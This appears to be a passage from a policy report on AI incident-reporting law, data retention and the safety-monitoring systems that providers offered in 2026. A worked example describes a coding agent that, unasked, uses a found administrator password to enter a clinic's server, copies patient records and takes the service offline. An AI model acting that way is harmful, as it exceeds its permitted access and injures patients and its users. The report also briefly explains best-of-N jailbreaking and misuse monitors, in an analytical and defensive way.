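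Members of the public can also report incidents, so GitHub could do so voluntarily. The office has to review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's. Reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 outsiders could not learn from official records how many incidents developers had reported.

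New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, which should include a model that New York developers use through Copilot. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the act defines catastrophic risk as California does and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee its implementation. The state's attorney general will enforce it, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance.

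New York's act gives platforms no special role either. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, it does not create a separate regulated class for companies that only deploy AI. But IRMI explains that members of the public can report incidents, and that should include platforms.

New York's deadline is shorter. Under the governor's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. A developer with no logs may need weeks to determine that, so the shorter deadline may not lead to much earlier reports of incidents on platforms.

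Under the memo, a developer's incident report may also describe the limits of what the developer knows if an unaffiliated company has modified the model. It is unclear whether this helps OpenAI with Copilot, because GitHub could offer Astra without modifying it, and OpenAI might know just as little about what happened.

### Data protection and the limits on keeping prompts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns different duties to the *controller*, which decides how and why to use personal data, and the *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a bank's employees use Copilot, the bank is normally the controller of personal data in their prompts. GitHub is the bank's processor, and OpenAI is a further processor working for GitHub.

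Abuse monitoring complicates these roles. If OpenAI keeps the bank's prompts to enforce its usage policy or protect the public, it is pursuing its own purpose, and a regulator may treat it as a controller for that processing. OpenAI would then need its own legal basis, most likely a legitimate interest in preventing misuse, which it must weigh against the interests of the people in the data. These may include bank customers whose names a developer left in a test file and who do not know that OpenAI received their details.

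The GDPR allows a company to keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as it needs it. It doesn't forbid abuse logs or set a fixed number of days for keeping them, but a provider can more easily justify keeping suspicious prompts for a month than keeping everything for two years. The provider could use its own past cases to support the period it chooses, for example by showing how long misuse continued before anyone noticed.

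Article 55 of the AI Act requires a provider to "keep track of" information about serious incidents, and a provider might argue that this obliges it to keep prompts. The argument is fairly good for preserving evidence once the provider suspects a particular incident, but much weaker for storing every prompt in advance, because Article 55 does not mention prompts and the Code's retention rule does not override other EU law.

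### A worked example: a harmful agent in Europe

Suppose a developer at a French software company is fixing a booking system for a German clinic. On 2 November 2026 he asks Copilot's command-line tool, running GPT-6 Astra, to find the fault. The agent discovers an old administrator password in a configuration file. Without being asked, it uses the password to log in to the clinic's live server, copies 40,000 patient records to the developer's laptop as test data, and takes the booking system offline for a day.

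If the request went to OpenAI's servers, OpenAI's misalignment monitor might detect the problem within minutes, and OpenAI could then alert GitHub, its customer. If the request went to Azure, or the monitor missed the problem, the clinic would probably notice first because patients could no longer book appointments.

| Party | How it might find out | What it must report |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic | Its server logs | The data breach, to the German data protection authority within 72 hours; possibly a cyber incident, to the national authority within 24 hours |
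| The software company | The developer or the clinic | The data breach, to the clinic without undue delay, if it works as the clinic's processor; nothing under the AI Act |
| GitHub | An alert from OpenAI or a complaint from its customer | Nothing under the AI Act; possibly something under its contracts |
| OpenAI | Its monitor, GitHub or the press | A serious incident, to the AI Office within 5 or 15 days of learning that Astra was involved |

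Suppose OpenAI's monitor missed it. The clinic finds the copied records on 5 November and reports the breach by 8 November, not yet knowing that an AI agent was involved. It traces the login to the software company on 12 November, and the company contacts GitHub on 16 November. GitHub informs OpenAI on 23 November, though the AI Act does not require it to. If OpenAI has five days, it must report by 28 November, 26 days after the agent acted.

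OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default, so the prompts would still exist on 23 November. Under ZDR, OpenAI would have to ask the software company for any session history left on the developer's laptop. The company may be reluctant to provide it, since the history could show that the developer had turned off approval requests.

If the monitor flagged the session on 2 November but no employee looked at the alert, it is unclear whether OpenAI became "aware" that day. A strict reading would encourage providers to review alerts quickly, but it might also discourage them from running monitors that produce many false alarms.

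The deadline is also uncertain. OpenAI has five days if this is a serious cybersecurity breach, but it might argue that the incident only infringed the patients' privacy rights, which would give it 15 days. Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

California's law would probably not require a report, because the damage is far too small and nobody was injured. New York's law would not yet be in force.

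### Can contracts assign the responsibility?

Cobbe, Veale and Singh described the general problem in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). When several companies supply parts of an AI service, the way those parts work together can cause harm, while each company sees and controls only some of them. If a law makes one company responsible, it may be one that could not have known about the problem. In the clinic's case, OpenAI supplied the model, GitHub supplied the tool that ran the model's commands, and the software company gave that tool access to the password, so each could plausibly blame the other two.

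OpenAI and GitHub could arguably settle this by contract, since they have the lawyers and engineers to do it well. GitHub could agree to forward serious complaints within a day, keep agents' session logs for three months, and help OpenAI answer questions from the AI Office. The Code suggests, but does not require, agreements to share information about risks.

The GDPR provides some evidence for this reply. It requires a written contract between controller and processor, specifies much of its content, and requires the processor to tell the controller about a data breach. A regulator therefore has a clear way to learn that patient records were stolen, but would learn of Astra's part in the theft only through voluntary cooperation or under private terms that outsiders cannot read.

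Leaving everything to private contracts has disadvantages. The clinic has no say in what OpenAI and GitHub agree. A provider that wants GitHub's business may accept weaker reporting terms than patients or regulators would choose. OpenAI can pay GitHub to help with OpenAI's duties under Article 55, but OpenAI remains answerable to the AI Office if GitHub does this badly.

The law could instead require a platform to tell the provider promptly once it has good reason to believe the provider's model contributed to a serious incident. In the example, this could have saved up to a week without requiring anyone to store more prompts.

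## June 2026: Anthropic requires data retention on every platform

None of these laws expressly requires a model provider to store every prompt. Anthropic introduced such a rule itself on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To use either model, customers had to accept that their prompts and the model's responses would be stored for 30 days, whichever company ran the servers.

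Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to approved partners, while Fable 5 is open to everyone but has extra safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology. When these safeguards block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Anthropic said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), a commentary by the analyst firm Forrester.

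### Covered models

Anthropic calls a model subject to these extra rules a *covered model*. Its *Covered Models* defines the term as a model that is much more capable than earlier ones, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, and poses a higher risk if misused. Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to the list on 31 August and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its other models stayed under customers' existing terms.

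The definition refers to "capability thresholds" but does not give any, so customers cannot predict which models will join the list. Cyber risk influenced the retention decision, but cyberattacks are not among the four threats in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post on the report's cybersecurity content, points out that cyberattacks therefore have no formal rating or threshold in the policy. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, has a formal cyber rating but no compulsory retention on Copilot.

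The rule affected organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), either directly with Anthropic or through a cloud host. It changed nothing for people with consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

### Who can read the stored text

On launch day, Anthropic promised that its employees could read a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use software that stopped them from copying, exporting or downloading the text, and a tamper-proof log would record every access. These promises come from a copy of Anthropic's help page in lebovic's *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a post on the developer forum Hacker News.

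Anthropic later loosened some of this. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a newer version of the same page, lists a flag for potential harm as only one example of when staff may read a conversation, and it omits the earlier promise about copying and downloading. The tamper-proof log remains, and eligible customers can still add their own encryption keys and receive records of who looked at their data.

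The exceptions to the 30-day limit also changed. At launch, Anthropic could keep text longer if it was part of a safety investigation or if the law required it. Under the newer version, a flag from an automated system is enough, so Anthropic could keep text longer because of a classifier's mistake, even if no person has opened an investigation. The list of covered models still refers to a safety investigation, so Anthropic's pages are now inconsistent.

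Anthropic also published a technical white paper about the threats to the stored data and the controls that protect it. Forrester says the paper covers the cases in which Anthropic keeps data for more than 30 days. The newer help page no longer mentions the paper.

### Why 30 days

Anthropic requires data retention because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts will produce at least one success about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A classifier that checks each request separately may miss the one that worked, but anyone comparing the stored prompts would find 300 near-copies.

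Software can send 300 requests in minutes, so a provider that kept prompts for a day would usually have a record of the whole attempt and wouldn't need a month of storage to catch it.

Anthropic's other examples, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, better support a longer retention period. Thirty days of logs could have covered most of the GTG-2002 extortion campaign, but only the last part of the nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets. Anthropic does not explain on its help pages why it chose 30 days instead of 7 or 90.

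### Section F

The rule's contractual basis is section F of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which supplement a business customer's main contract. The customer agrees that Anthropic may store and review prompts, responses and "other data" about the use of a covered model. This overrides any ZDR commitment Anthropic had made. Section F sets no time limit. Anthropic set the 30-day retention period in its launch announcement and on its help pages, and has already edited the help pages more than once.

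Section F also changed what Anthropic may do with data on other companies' clouds. Anthropic stated in an earlier version of the *Service Specific Terms* that its technology gave it no access to customers' content on Amazon Bedrock or Google's equivalent, Vertex AI. That statement is now subject to section F, under which Anthropic processes data about covered models from those clouds "on Customer's behalf".

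This describes Anthropic as a processor under the GDPR. But the customer did not ask for the safety reviews, so a regulator might treat Anthropic as a controller, as it might treat OpenAI over its abuse logs.

### The rule on each route

The same rule works differently depending on how a customer reaches the model.

| Route | What the customer has to do | Where the stored text is | Who can review it |
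|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform | Turn on retention for a workspace | With Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Claude Platform on AWS | The same | With Anthropic, under the same controls | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Amazon Bedrock, June 2026 | Agree to share data with the provider | Disputed | Anthropic, according to AWS |
| Amazon Bedrock, by September 2026 | Agree to review by AWS | In AWS | AWS staff |
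| Google Cloud | Turn on retention | In Google Cloud | Not specified by Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Use an Azure subscription without ZDR | Not specified by Anthropic | Not specified by Anthropic |
| GitHub Copilot | For businesses, have an administrator enable the model | With Anthropic, according to GitHub | Not specified by GitHub |

Amazon sells Claude through two services. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, which customers pay for through an Amazon account. Amazon operates Bedrock, which has two rows in the table because its terms changed between June and September. Claude Code follows the settings of whichever service the developer connects it to.

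With most ways of getting access, a company can limit the retention requirement to part of its work. If it buys directly from Anthropic, it can turn on retention in one workspace and keep zero data retention (ZDR) in the others. On Foundry, it needs a second Azure subscription to do the same.

Bedrock enforces the choice through a retention setting for each account or project, and each model accepts only certain settings. In June, AWS's *Data retention* listed only `provider_data_share` for Fable 5. Bedrock blocked requests from customers who had not selected it. Selecting it did not cause AWS to share data from other models.

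The arrangement has a gap when Fable 5's classifiers decline a request and Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The rules for Opus then apply, so Bedrock does not retain the answer. The declined request presumably stays in storage, but an investigator who wanted to know whether a suspicious user got any help would not have Opus's response.

### Does Bedrock data leave AWS?

In June, Amazon and Anthropic gave customers different answers about whether retained data left AWS. AWS warned in its launch blog post that after a customer opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". It also stated in its documentation that Bedrock shared prompts and responses with Anthropic. Anthropic said on its help page that data retained through Bedrock stayed in AWS. But AWS (2026) also advertised, in a separate launch notice, that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure".

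*AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, a critique by the security research firm Securosis, suggested that both companies could be right. The text might be stored on Amazon's servers while Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. That would fit Anthropic's statement about storage, and AWS might describe Anthropic's access as crossing its security boundary. Neither company confirmed this explanation.

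AWS later changed the terms. *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock*, a test by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, reports that on 5 July an engineer could still call Fable 5 through one of Bedrock's interfaces after selecting `provider_data_share`. By 2 September, customers who wanted the newer Fable 5.1 had to select `aws_review` instead, according to Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Under `aws_review`, AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and its staff may review it, but Anthropic does not receive it.

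The later version of AWS's *Data retention* labels `provider_data_share` a legacy setting and states that Bedrock "does not share your content with model providers today". This settles the conflict in Anthropic's favour for current use, because the data stays in AWS. The word "today" leaves open whether AWS shared any content in the summer, before the change.

AWS may never have sent customers' prompts to Anthropic, and may have described in June a permission it had prepared but did not use. Its documentation was unreliable in other ways at the time. AWS stated on the same page both that it retained data from Opus 4.8 and that it did not retain Opus 4.8's response to a declined Fable request. Still, a company that used Fable 5 on Bedrock that summer should assume that Anthropic may have received its prompts, because the company agreed to let AWS share them.

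Accounts that selected `provider_data_share` in June still have that consent on file and can use the Fable models without changing anything. If AWS began sharing data again, those customers would already have given permission. AWS recommends that they switch to `aws_review`.

Anthropic got its retention rule on Bedrock, but Amazon now holds the logs and reviews them. That change matters more for provider oversight than the location of the servers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks on all stored Fable traffic and possible human review of what the classifiers flag, but it doesn't mention reporting the results to Anthropic. If someone split an attack between Bedrock and Anthropic's own platform, each company would hold only part of the evidence, for 30 days.

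### Fable 5 on Copilot

GitHub warned customers in its hosting documentation that Anthropic retained Fable 5 prompts and outputs to run classifiers that detect harmful use. The model was off by default for Business and Enterprise customers, so an administrator who enabled it accepted the retention on behalf of the organisation's developers, including any who never read the warning.

Other Claude models on Copilot kept their existing data terms, which for most features meant zero data retention (ZDR). If a developer switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 in the model menu, their data would be kept for 30 days, starting with the next prompt. People with individual subscriptions have no administrator to decide for them. GitHub did not mention a separate consent step for these users in its warning, so selecting the model may have been all that was required.

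GitHub referred customers to section F for more information. But section F binds Anthropic's own customer, which is GitHub. If Anthropic kept a bank's code for too long, the bank would have to complain to GitHub.

GitHub also doesn't specify which company's servers run Fable 5. It names Amazon, Anthropic and Google as hosts for the Claude models as a group and repeats Amazon's promise that Bedrock does not store prompts. That promise cannot apply to Fable 5 under Bedrock's normal retention rule. GitHub says Anthropic retains the data, so Copilot's Fable requests probably went to Anthropic's servers, at least in the early months.

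If so, Anthropic gained a month of text from a platform where it previously stored almost nothing. It may still have had trouble telling which requests came from the same person, unless GitHub sent an identifier for each developer. The text would help a little, because Copilot's prompts can include repository names and open files, which Anthropic could use to group requests by project. An attacker could avoid this by creating a new repository for each target.

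Cursor also displayed a warning about data retention, according to a comment in another Hacker News discussion, TomAnthony's *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*.

### Customers' objections

Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026). At launch, it had published endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and the payments company Stripe. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so these endorsements are weak evidence of what customers in general thought.

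The most common complaint was that Anthropic had broken a promise. Forrester told its readers that using a Mythos-class model cancelled a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. In the Bedrock discussion, one commenter said their large organisation had picked Claude only because of the earlier data policy. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that a German user called the change a "deal breaker".

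Anthropic answered that customers could keep ZDR on every other model, so strictly speaking it did not start storing data it had already promised to delete. But a company that had built its product on Claude and expected to upgrade now had to choose between the newest model and ZDR. Customers who had bought ZDR as a permanent feature of the service had good reason to feel misled.

US law requires health companies to sign a contract called a business associate agreement before a supplier handles patients' records for them. Some companies had one with Amazon but not with Anthropic, and InfoQ quotes a customer who asked whether they would now need both. Anthropic has since published a guide to the configurations in which covered models qualify under its own agreement. The later switch to review by AWS should also make compliance easier on Bedrock.

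European customers worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from US companies even when it is stored abroad. Securosis raised this concern about Anthropic, but keeping the logs in AWS does not remove the risk, because Amazon is also a US company. Deleting the prompts would, since neither company can hand over data it no longer has. Forrester observed that the 30-day period matched a White House framework for sharing new models with the government. That framework covers models before their release, not customers' prompts, so the match is poor evidence that the government would see the data.

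Software developers objected to the amount of data involved. One commenter in lebovic's thread wrote that with a coding agent, "all traffic" is "basically your entire codebase". This is a slight exaggeration, since an agent sends only the files it reads, but over a month of work that could be most of a project. In response to such concerns, Anthropic promised not to train models on the data or use it for anything other than safety. That promise does not help if an intruder steals the logs. Customers can reduce that risk by using Fable only in a separate workspace for less sensitive code, although they would often most want the best model for their most difficult code.

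Someone else in the Bedrock discussion compared the logs to the records a phone company keeps of a bank's calls, which regulators accept. But phone records are closer to metadata alone, since they show whom the bank called and for how long, and the logs also include the content of the prompts.

The commenter who complained about codebases also distrusted Anthropic's promise to delete data after 30 days "in almost all cases", and took it to mean that Anthropic could keep data for as long as it liked. The help page limits the exceptions to flagged content and legal duties, but it does not give a retention period for flagged content or the share of traffic that Anthropic's systems flag. If they flagged 1% of requests, a customer that sent 100,000 requests a month would have about 1,000 with no published deletion date, and could reasonably complain even though "almost all" was accurate.

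Securosis also criticized AWS for launching the retention setting together with the models, without warning security teams in advance. AWS shared nothing by default, but anyone with a suitable key could change the setting for a whole account, and AWS published instructions for blocking such changes only after the launch. Some companies' monitoring tools would have missed the change, because one of Bedrock's two interfaces recorded it in a different log.

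### Has retention caught anyone?

No public case appears to show that the June rule led Anthropic to discover misuse it would otherwise have missed. The campaigns Anthropic described in 2025 show that stored prompts help investigators, but those attackers used Anthropic's own products, and the evidence existed without the rule.

The August risk report came too early to provide much evidence. Its coverage ended on 15 July, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on it. Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks by then, because it was suspended from 12 June until 1 July (Classmethod, *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). The commentary also mentions relatively low adoption of Fable 5, which would have left Anthropic with less traffic to examine. The retention requirement may have contributed to the low adoption, but so may the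 suspension and the high price.

The rule also applied to companies with ZDR, which had generally needed approval to get it. The case for keeping a bank's prompts therefore depends mostly on the risk of stolen credentials and dishonest employees. The case is much stronger for a platform such as Copilot.

For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS uses a less intrusive approach and keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, again for up to 30 days. This exposes far less code, but it would lose the harmless-looking requests that Anthropic most wants to compare. To show that storing everything is worth the extra exposure, Anthropic could publish how many abusive accounts it could find only by comparing stored requests, how far back it had to look, and how many innocent customers' conversations its staff read in the process.

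Anthropic's later decisions suggest that it could do without the stored text for some customers. As it announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it offered eligible businesses zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and 5.1 while it developed a system to keep the data in storage that the businesses controlled. Its real-time classifiers still checked these businesses' requests.

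## August to November 2026: safety monitoring on data the customer holds

Finding misuse across many requests requires a record of them, but the provider doesn't have to keep that record itself. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Both systems let business customers store their own prompts and responses. The provider's software searches this record for signs of misuse, and the provider's staff do not need to read it.

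Commercial pressure helps explain the timing. Anthropic had warned that its 30-day retention rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not follow, and said on 19 August that it could safely offer its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data. A day later Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, wrote on X that the company was working with more than 100 customers on monitoring within the customers' own infrastructure, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September.

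### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI already ran safety checks on traffic under zero data retention (ZDR), but only on one interaction at a time. PSP adds a check across related interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the steps below.

1. The customer's software sends a prompt, the model answers, and the existing safety systems check that exchange by itself.
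2. The prompt and response go into storage. With ZDR, this is infrastructure that the customer controls. In August OpenAI was also developing a version that uses its own servers, with encryption keys that the customer controls.
3. Automated systems compare related interactions. OpenAI's examples of what they might find include repeated attempts to get past safeguards, coordination across accounts, and an agent that keeps working after the user has told it to stop.
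4. If the systems identify a risk, OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the customer. The customer can investigate using its own records and, if it wants to appeal, can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

PSP covers eligible business and API customers but not consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

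OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the software identifies related interactions. For a bank with its own API account, they could be everything the bank sends. For GitHub, they could be the traffic of millions of unrelated users, and the software would need an identifier for each developer or company to separate them.

The software must also decrypt the customer's text to compare it. OpenAI promises that its personnel have no copy of the keys, which is narrower than promising that no OpenAI system can read the text. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses possible technical guarantees, including confidential computing, which processes data in a protected area of a chip, and remote attestation, in which the hardware proves which software it is running. A customer could then release its key only to a monitoring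 program it had approved.

Tetali also lists problems with such designs, including appeals, incidents and software updates. For example, if OpenAI updates its monitor every week to keep up with attackers, the customer must either approve a new program every week, which is slow, or trust OpenAI to approve it, which weakens the guarantee.

Even with PSP, OpenAI's servers process readable text while the model answers. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and responses from the company during processing as well. Any safety classifiers would presumably have to run inside the same protected environment.

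Under PSP, the customer keeps a copy of prompts that, under ordinary ZDR, might not have existed anywhere a day later. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, explained why in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report: a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time. A court could therefore order the customer to hand over the stored prompts. The customer would at least receive the order itself and could contest it, and a thief would have to break into many companies' storage to steal what one provider's logs might have contained.

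### Private Retention and Safety Retention

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers. The late November version of its API documentation describes two arrangements that can replace it. OpenAI must notify the affected customer in writing before using either.

Under *Private Retention*, previously called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Its staff do not review the content unless the law requires it. The only condition OpenAI sets for imposing this arrangement is the notice. The entry does not specify who holds the encryption keys, although in August OpenAI had promised customer-controlled keys for content on its own servers.

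*Safety Retention* allows people to read some of the content. OpenAI can impose it if doing so is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep and review content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its usage policies or the customer's agreement. It therefore needs a stronger reason to impose Safety Retention than to read a particular conversation afterwards. For example, if OpenAI imposed it because of a suspected cyberattack, its staff could also read a flagged conversation about something much less serious.

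It isn't entirely clear how much Private Retention stores. The general description covers "customer content" without limits, but OpenAI's entry for one interface mentions only flagged content and a sample of requests, and says the same policy applies to its main Responses API. The difference matters for attacks made of harmless-looking steps. If the classifiers missed every step of a 20-step attack and OpenAI kept a random 10% of unflagged requests, it could expect to have only two of the steps. Safety Retention has a similar weakness, because it keeps only what the classifiers flag.

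Both fallbacks work on three interfaces for generating text and decisions, but not on those for images, embeddings or live audio. In Europe, a customer using either fallback can still keep its data in the region. For its other regions outside the United States, OpenAI lists only ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring as qualifying for regional storage, so a company in Japan that lost ZDR might also have trouble keeping its data there.

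On Copilot, the affected customer would be GitHub. OpenAI could make one model ineligible for ZDR on GitHub's account and would have to notify GitHub, but the stored code would belong to GitHub's customers. A bank that chose Copilot for its ZDR terms would depend on GitHub to tell it if those terms changed.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS has three options that a customer can turn on separately: storage in its own cloud account, encryption with its own keys, and fully automated review. Suppose a bank turns on all three and its developers use Claude Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's API.

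Each request still passes through Anthropic's real-time classifiers. The prompt and response then go to the bank's storage account at Amazon or Google, and the temporary copies are promptly deleted, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. The bank must keep the text for 30 days. When Anthropic announced the system, The Stack wrote that customers could store data under their own retention policies. This probably means only that they can keep it for longer than 30 days, since Metz reports that the 30-day requirement remains.

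Automated software then analyses a rolling window of this traffic, dropping the oldest requests as new ones arrive. It looks for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and the use of stolen credentials. Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service would run Anthropic's software, which would do "occasional 15-minute scans". This could mean that a scan takes 15 minutes or that one starts every 15 minutes, which would allow much faster detection.

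When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a *Safety Case*, a report that includes the category of harm, the case's status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. The bank can load these reports into its existing system for security alerts. Its security team reads the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic receives an alert and monitoring metadata, but Abdullahi and Metz agree that it cannot open the conversations.

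In September Anthropic had said only that flags went "directly to the customer". The alert to Anthropic, which Metz reported in November, considerably strengthens provider oversight. Without it, a customer could have ignored a serious case and Anthropic might not have known the case existed.

Anthropic said that EFS required no review by its employees, which doesn't rule out review in some circumstances. A group of large banks that helped design the system said they had worked out "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", but the announcement does not list those conditions.

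Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and moving the data. Anthropic expects the storage fees to be "immaterial", and a rough estimate suggests that the volume is manageable even for coding agents, which send a lot of text. If each developer's agent makes 500 requests a day, each of 400 kilobytes, a company with 1,000 developers would store about 4.4 terabytes in a month of 22 working days. This data would probably include most of the company's source code.

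### The two designs compared

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The customer's infrastructure, under ZDR; OpenAI's servers in the other version it previewed | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses this option |
| Encryption keys | Controlled by the customer, for content on OpenAI's servers | Controlled by the customer, if it chooses this option |
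| Alerts | Full alert to the customer; category and severity to OpenAI | Safety Case to the customer; alert and metadata to Anthropic |
| Who may read content | The customer; OpenAI staff if the customer shares it | The customer; no review by Anthropic staff required |
| Who can suspend access | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Cost | No price in the announcement | Free from Anthropic; the cloud provider charges for storage and use |
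| Availability | Listed in OpenAI's documentation by late November, with technical requirements | Public beta since 23 November for eligible customers |

In August Gogia said the two companies disagreed about evidence. By his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case data and the provider to keep the alert. For customers that qualify for EFS, Anthropic largely accepted OpenAI's arrangement, but it kept the older one for everyone else who uses its most capable models.

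An alert is hard to judge without the content that triggered it. Suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers and thieves have stolen access keys from 10 of them. If the monitor detects eight of these thefts and wrongly flags 1% of the other customers, the provider receives about 108 alerts, about 7% of them real. Each alert might read "cyber, high severity". Suspending all 108 customers would cut off about 100 innocent companies, so the provider has to ask each customer what happened and decide whether to believe the answer. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of how it would handle such false positives.

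If someone steals a customer's key, the customer's answer is usually trustworthy, because the thief is using the customer's money and name, and the customer can check whether an employee made the requests. The same is true if an agent misbehaves on its own, because the customer's systems may be at risk and the customer can stop the agent.

### Who is the customer on a coding platform?

When a bank buys Claude directly, it is clear who gets the storage, the keys and the alerts. On Copilot, however, Anthropic contracts with GitHub, which contracts with the bank.

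If GitHub held the storage, it would have to keep the prompts that business customers send from an editor, which it now discards. GitHub could investigate misuse across all its customers, but an outside company would hold the bank's code for 30 days, which ZDR was supposed to prevent. If each bank held its own storage, it would keep control of its code and its security team would get the alerts. GitHub might then know little about misuse on its own platform unless the bank or Anthropic told it.

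In Anthropic's announcement of EFS, platform companies differed on who would hold the data. Cognition, which sells autonomous coding agents, said that "customer data and identities never leave our side", so Cognition itself would hold the data. Factory, another coding-agent company, spoke of keeping its customers in control of proprietary data. Snowflake, a data company that offers Claude to its own customers, said the data would stay in the customer's environment. These short promotional statements do not describe a finished product, but the difference matters to a developer's employer. With Cognition's arrangement, the employer has to trust Cognition instead of Anthropic, while Factory's wording suggests that the employer might not have to trust either company with stored code.

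If Cognition keeps its promise about identities and Anthropic never learns who sent a request, only Cognition can connect an alert to a person. That could work well, since Cognition has the account records, but Anthropic would depend on Cognition's investigation.

Anthropic said in September that it was working to support third-party products whose customers qualify for EFS. Its November rules for covered models allow certain products built on Claude to offer temporary ZDR to their eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. A platform therefore cannot grant the exemption on its own, and individual subscribers appear to be excluded.

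### Copilot's terms for Fable 5.1 and 5.2

GitHub published its version of these terms on 1 September, when it added Claude Fable 5.1 to Copilot. The default terms are the same as for Fable 5, and GitHub considers that an administrator who enables the model has acknowledged the retention requirement.

Eligible enterprises can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR until the end of 2026. They have to request access from their GitHub account team, because GitHub's ordinary support staff cannot determine eligibility or grant access. After approval, an administrator must enable the models. GitHub then sends the enterprise's Fable requests to separate endpoints that do not retain data.

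Anthropic can therefore handle data differently for two developers who choose Fable 5.1 from the same menu. It stores the prompt of a developer with a personal Pro+ subscription. If the developer works for an approved bank, Anthropic's classifiers check the request, but Anthropic stores nothing. Until EFS replaces the exemption, Anthropic therefore can't look for misuse across the bank's Fable requests. The bank can supervise its own staff, but an attacker with a stolen employee account could also send requests.

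GitHub says that once the exemption ends, "continued use of the models will require EFS". Eligible customers will be able to choose storage and encryption keys they control, which suggests that GitHub expects each enterprise to have its own storage. GitHub does not say in the announcement who would receive the alerts, or whether an enterprise could go back to ordinary retention by Anthropic.

Anthropic's temporary ZDR option also applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which became a covered model on 9 November. But GitHub's September exemption for approved enterprises names only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so it may not cover the newer model. Anthropic doesn't list Copilot among the places where Fable 5.2 is available, but it doesn't list Copilot for Fable 5.1 either, so the omission doesn't show whether Copilot offers Fable 5.2 or on what terms.

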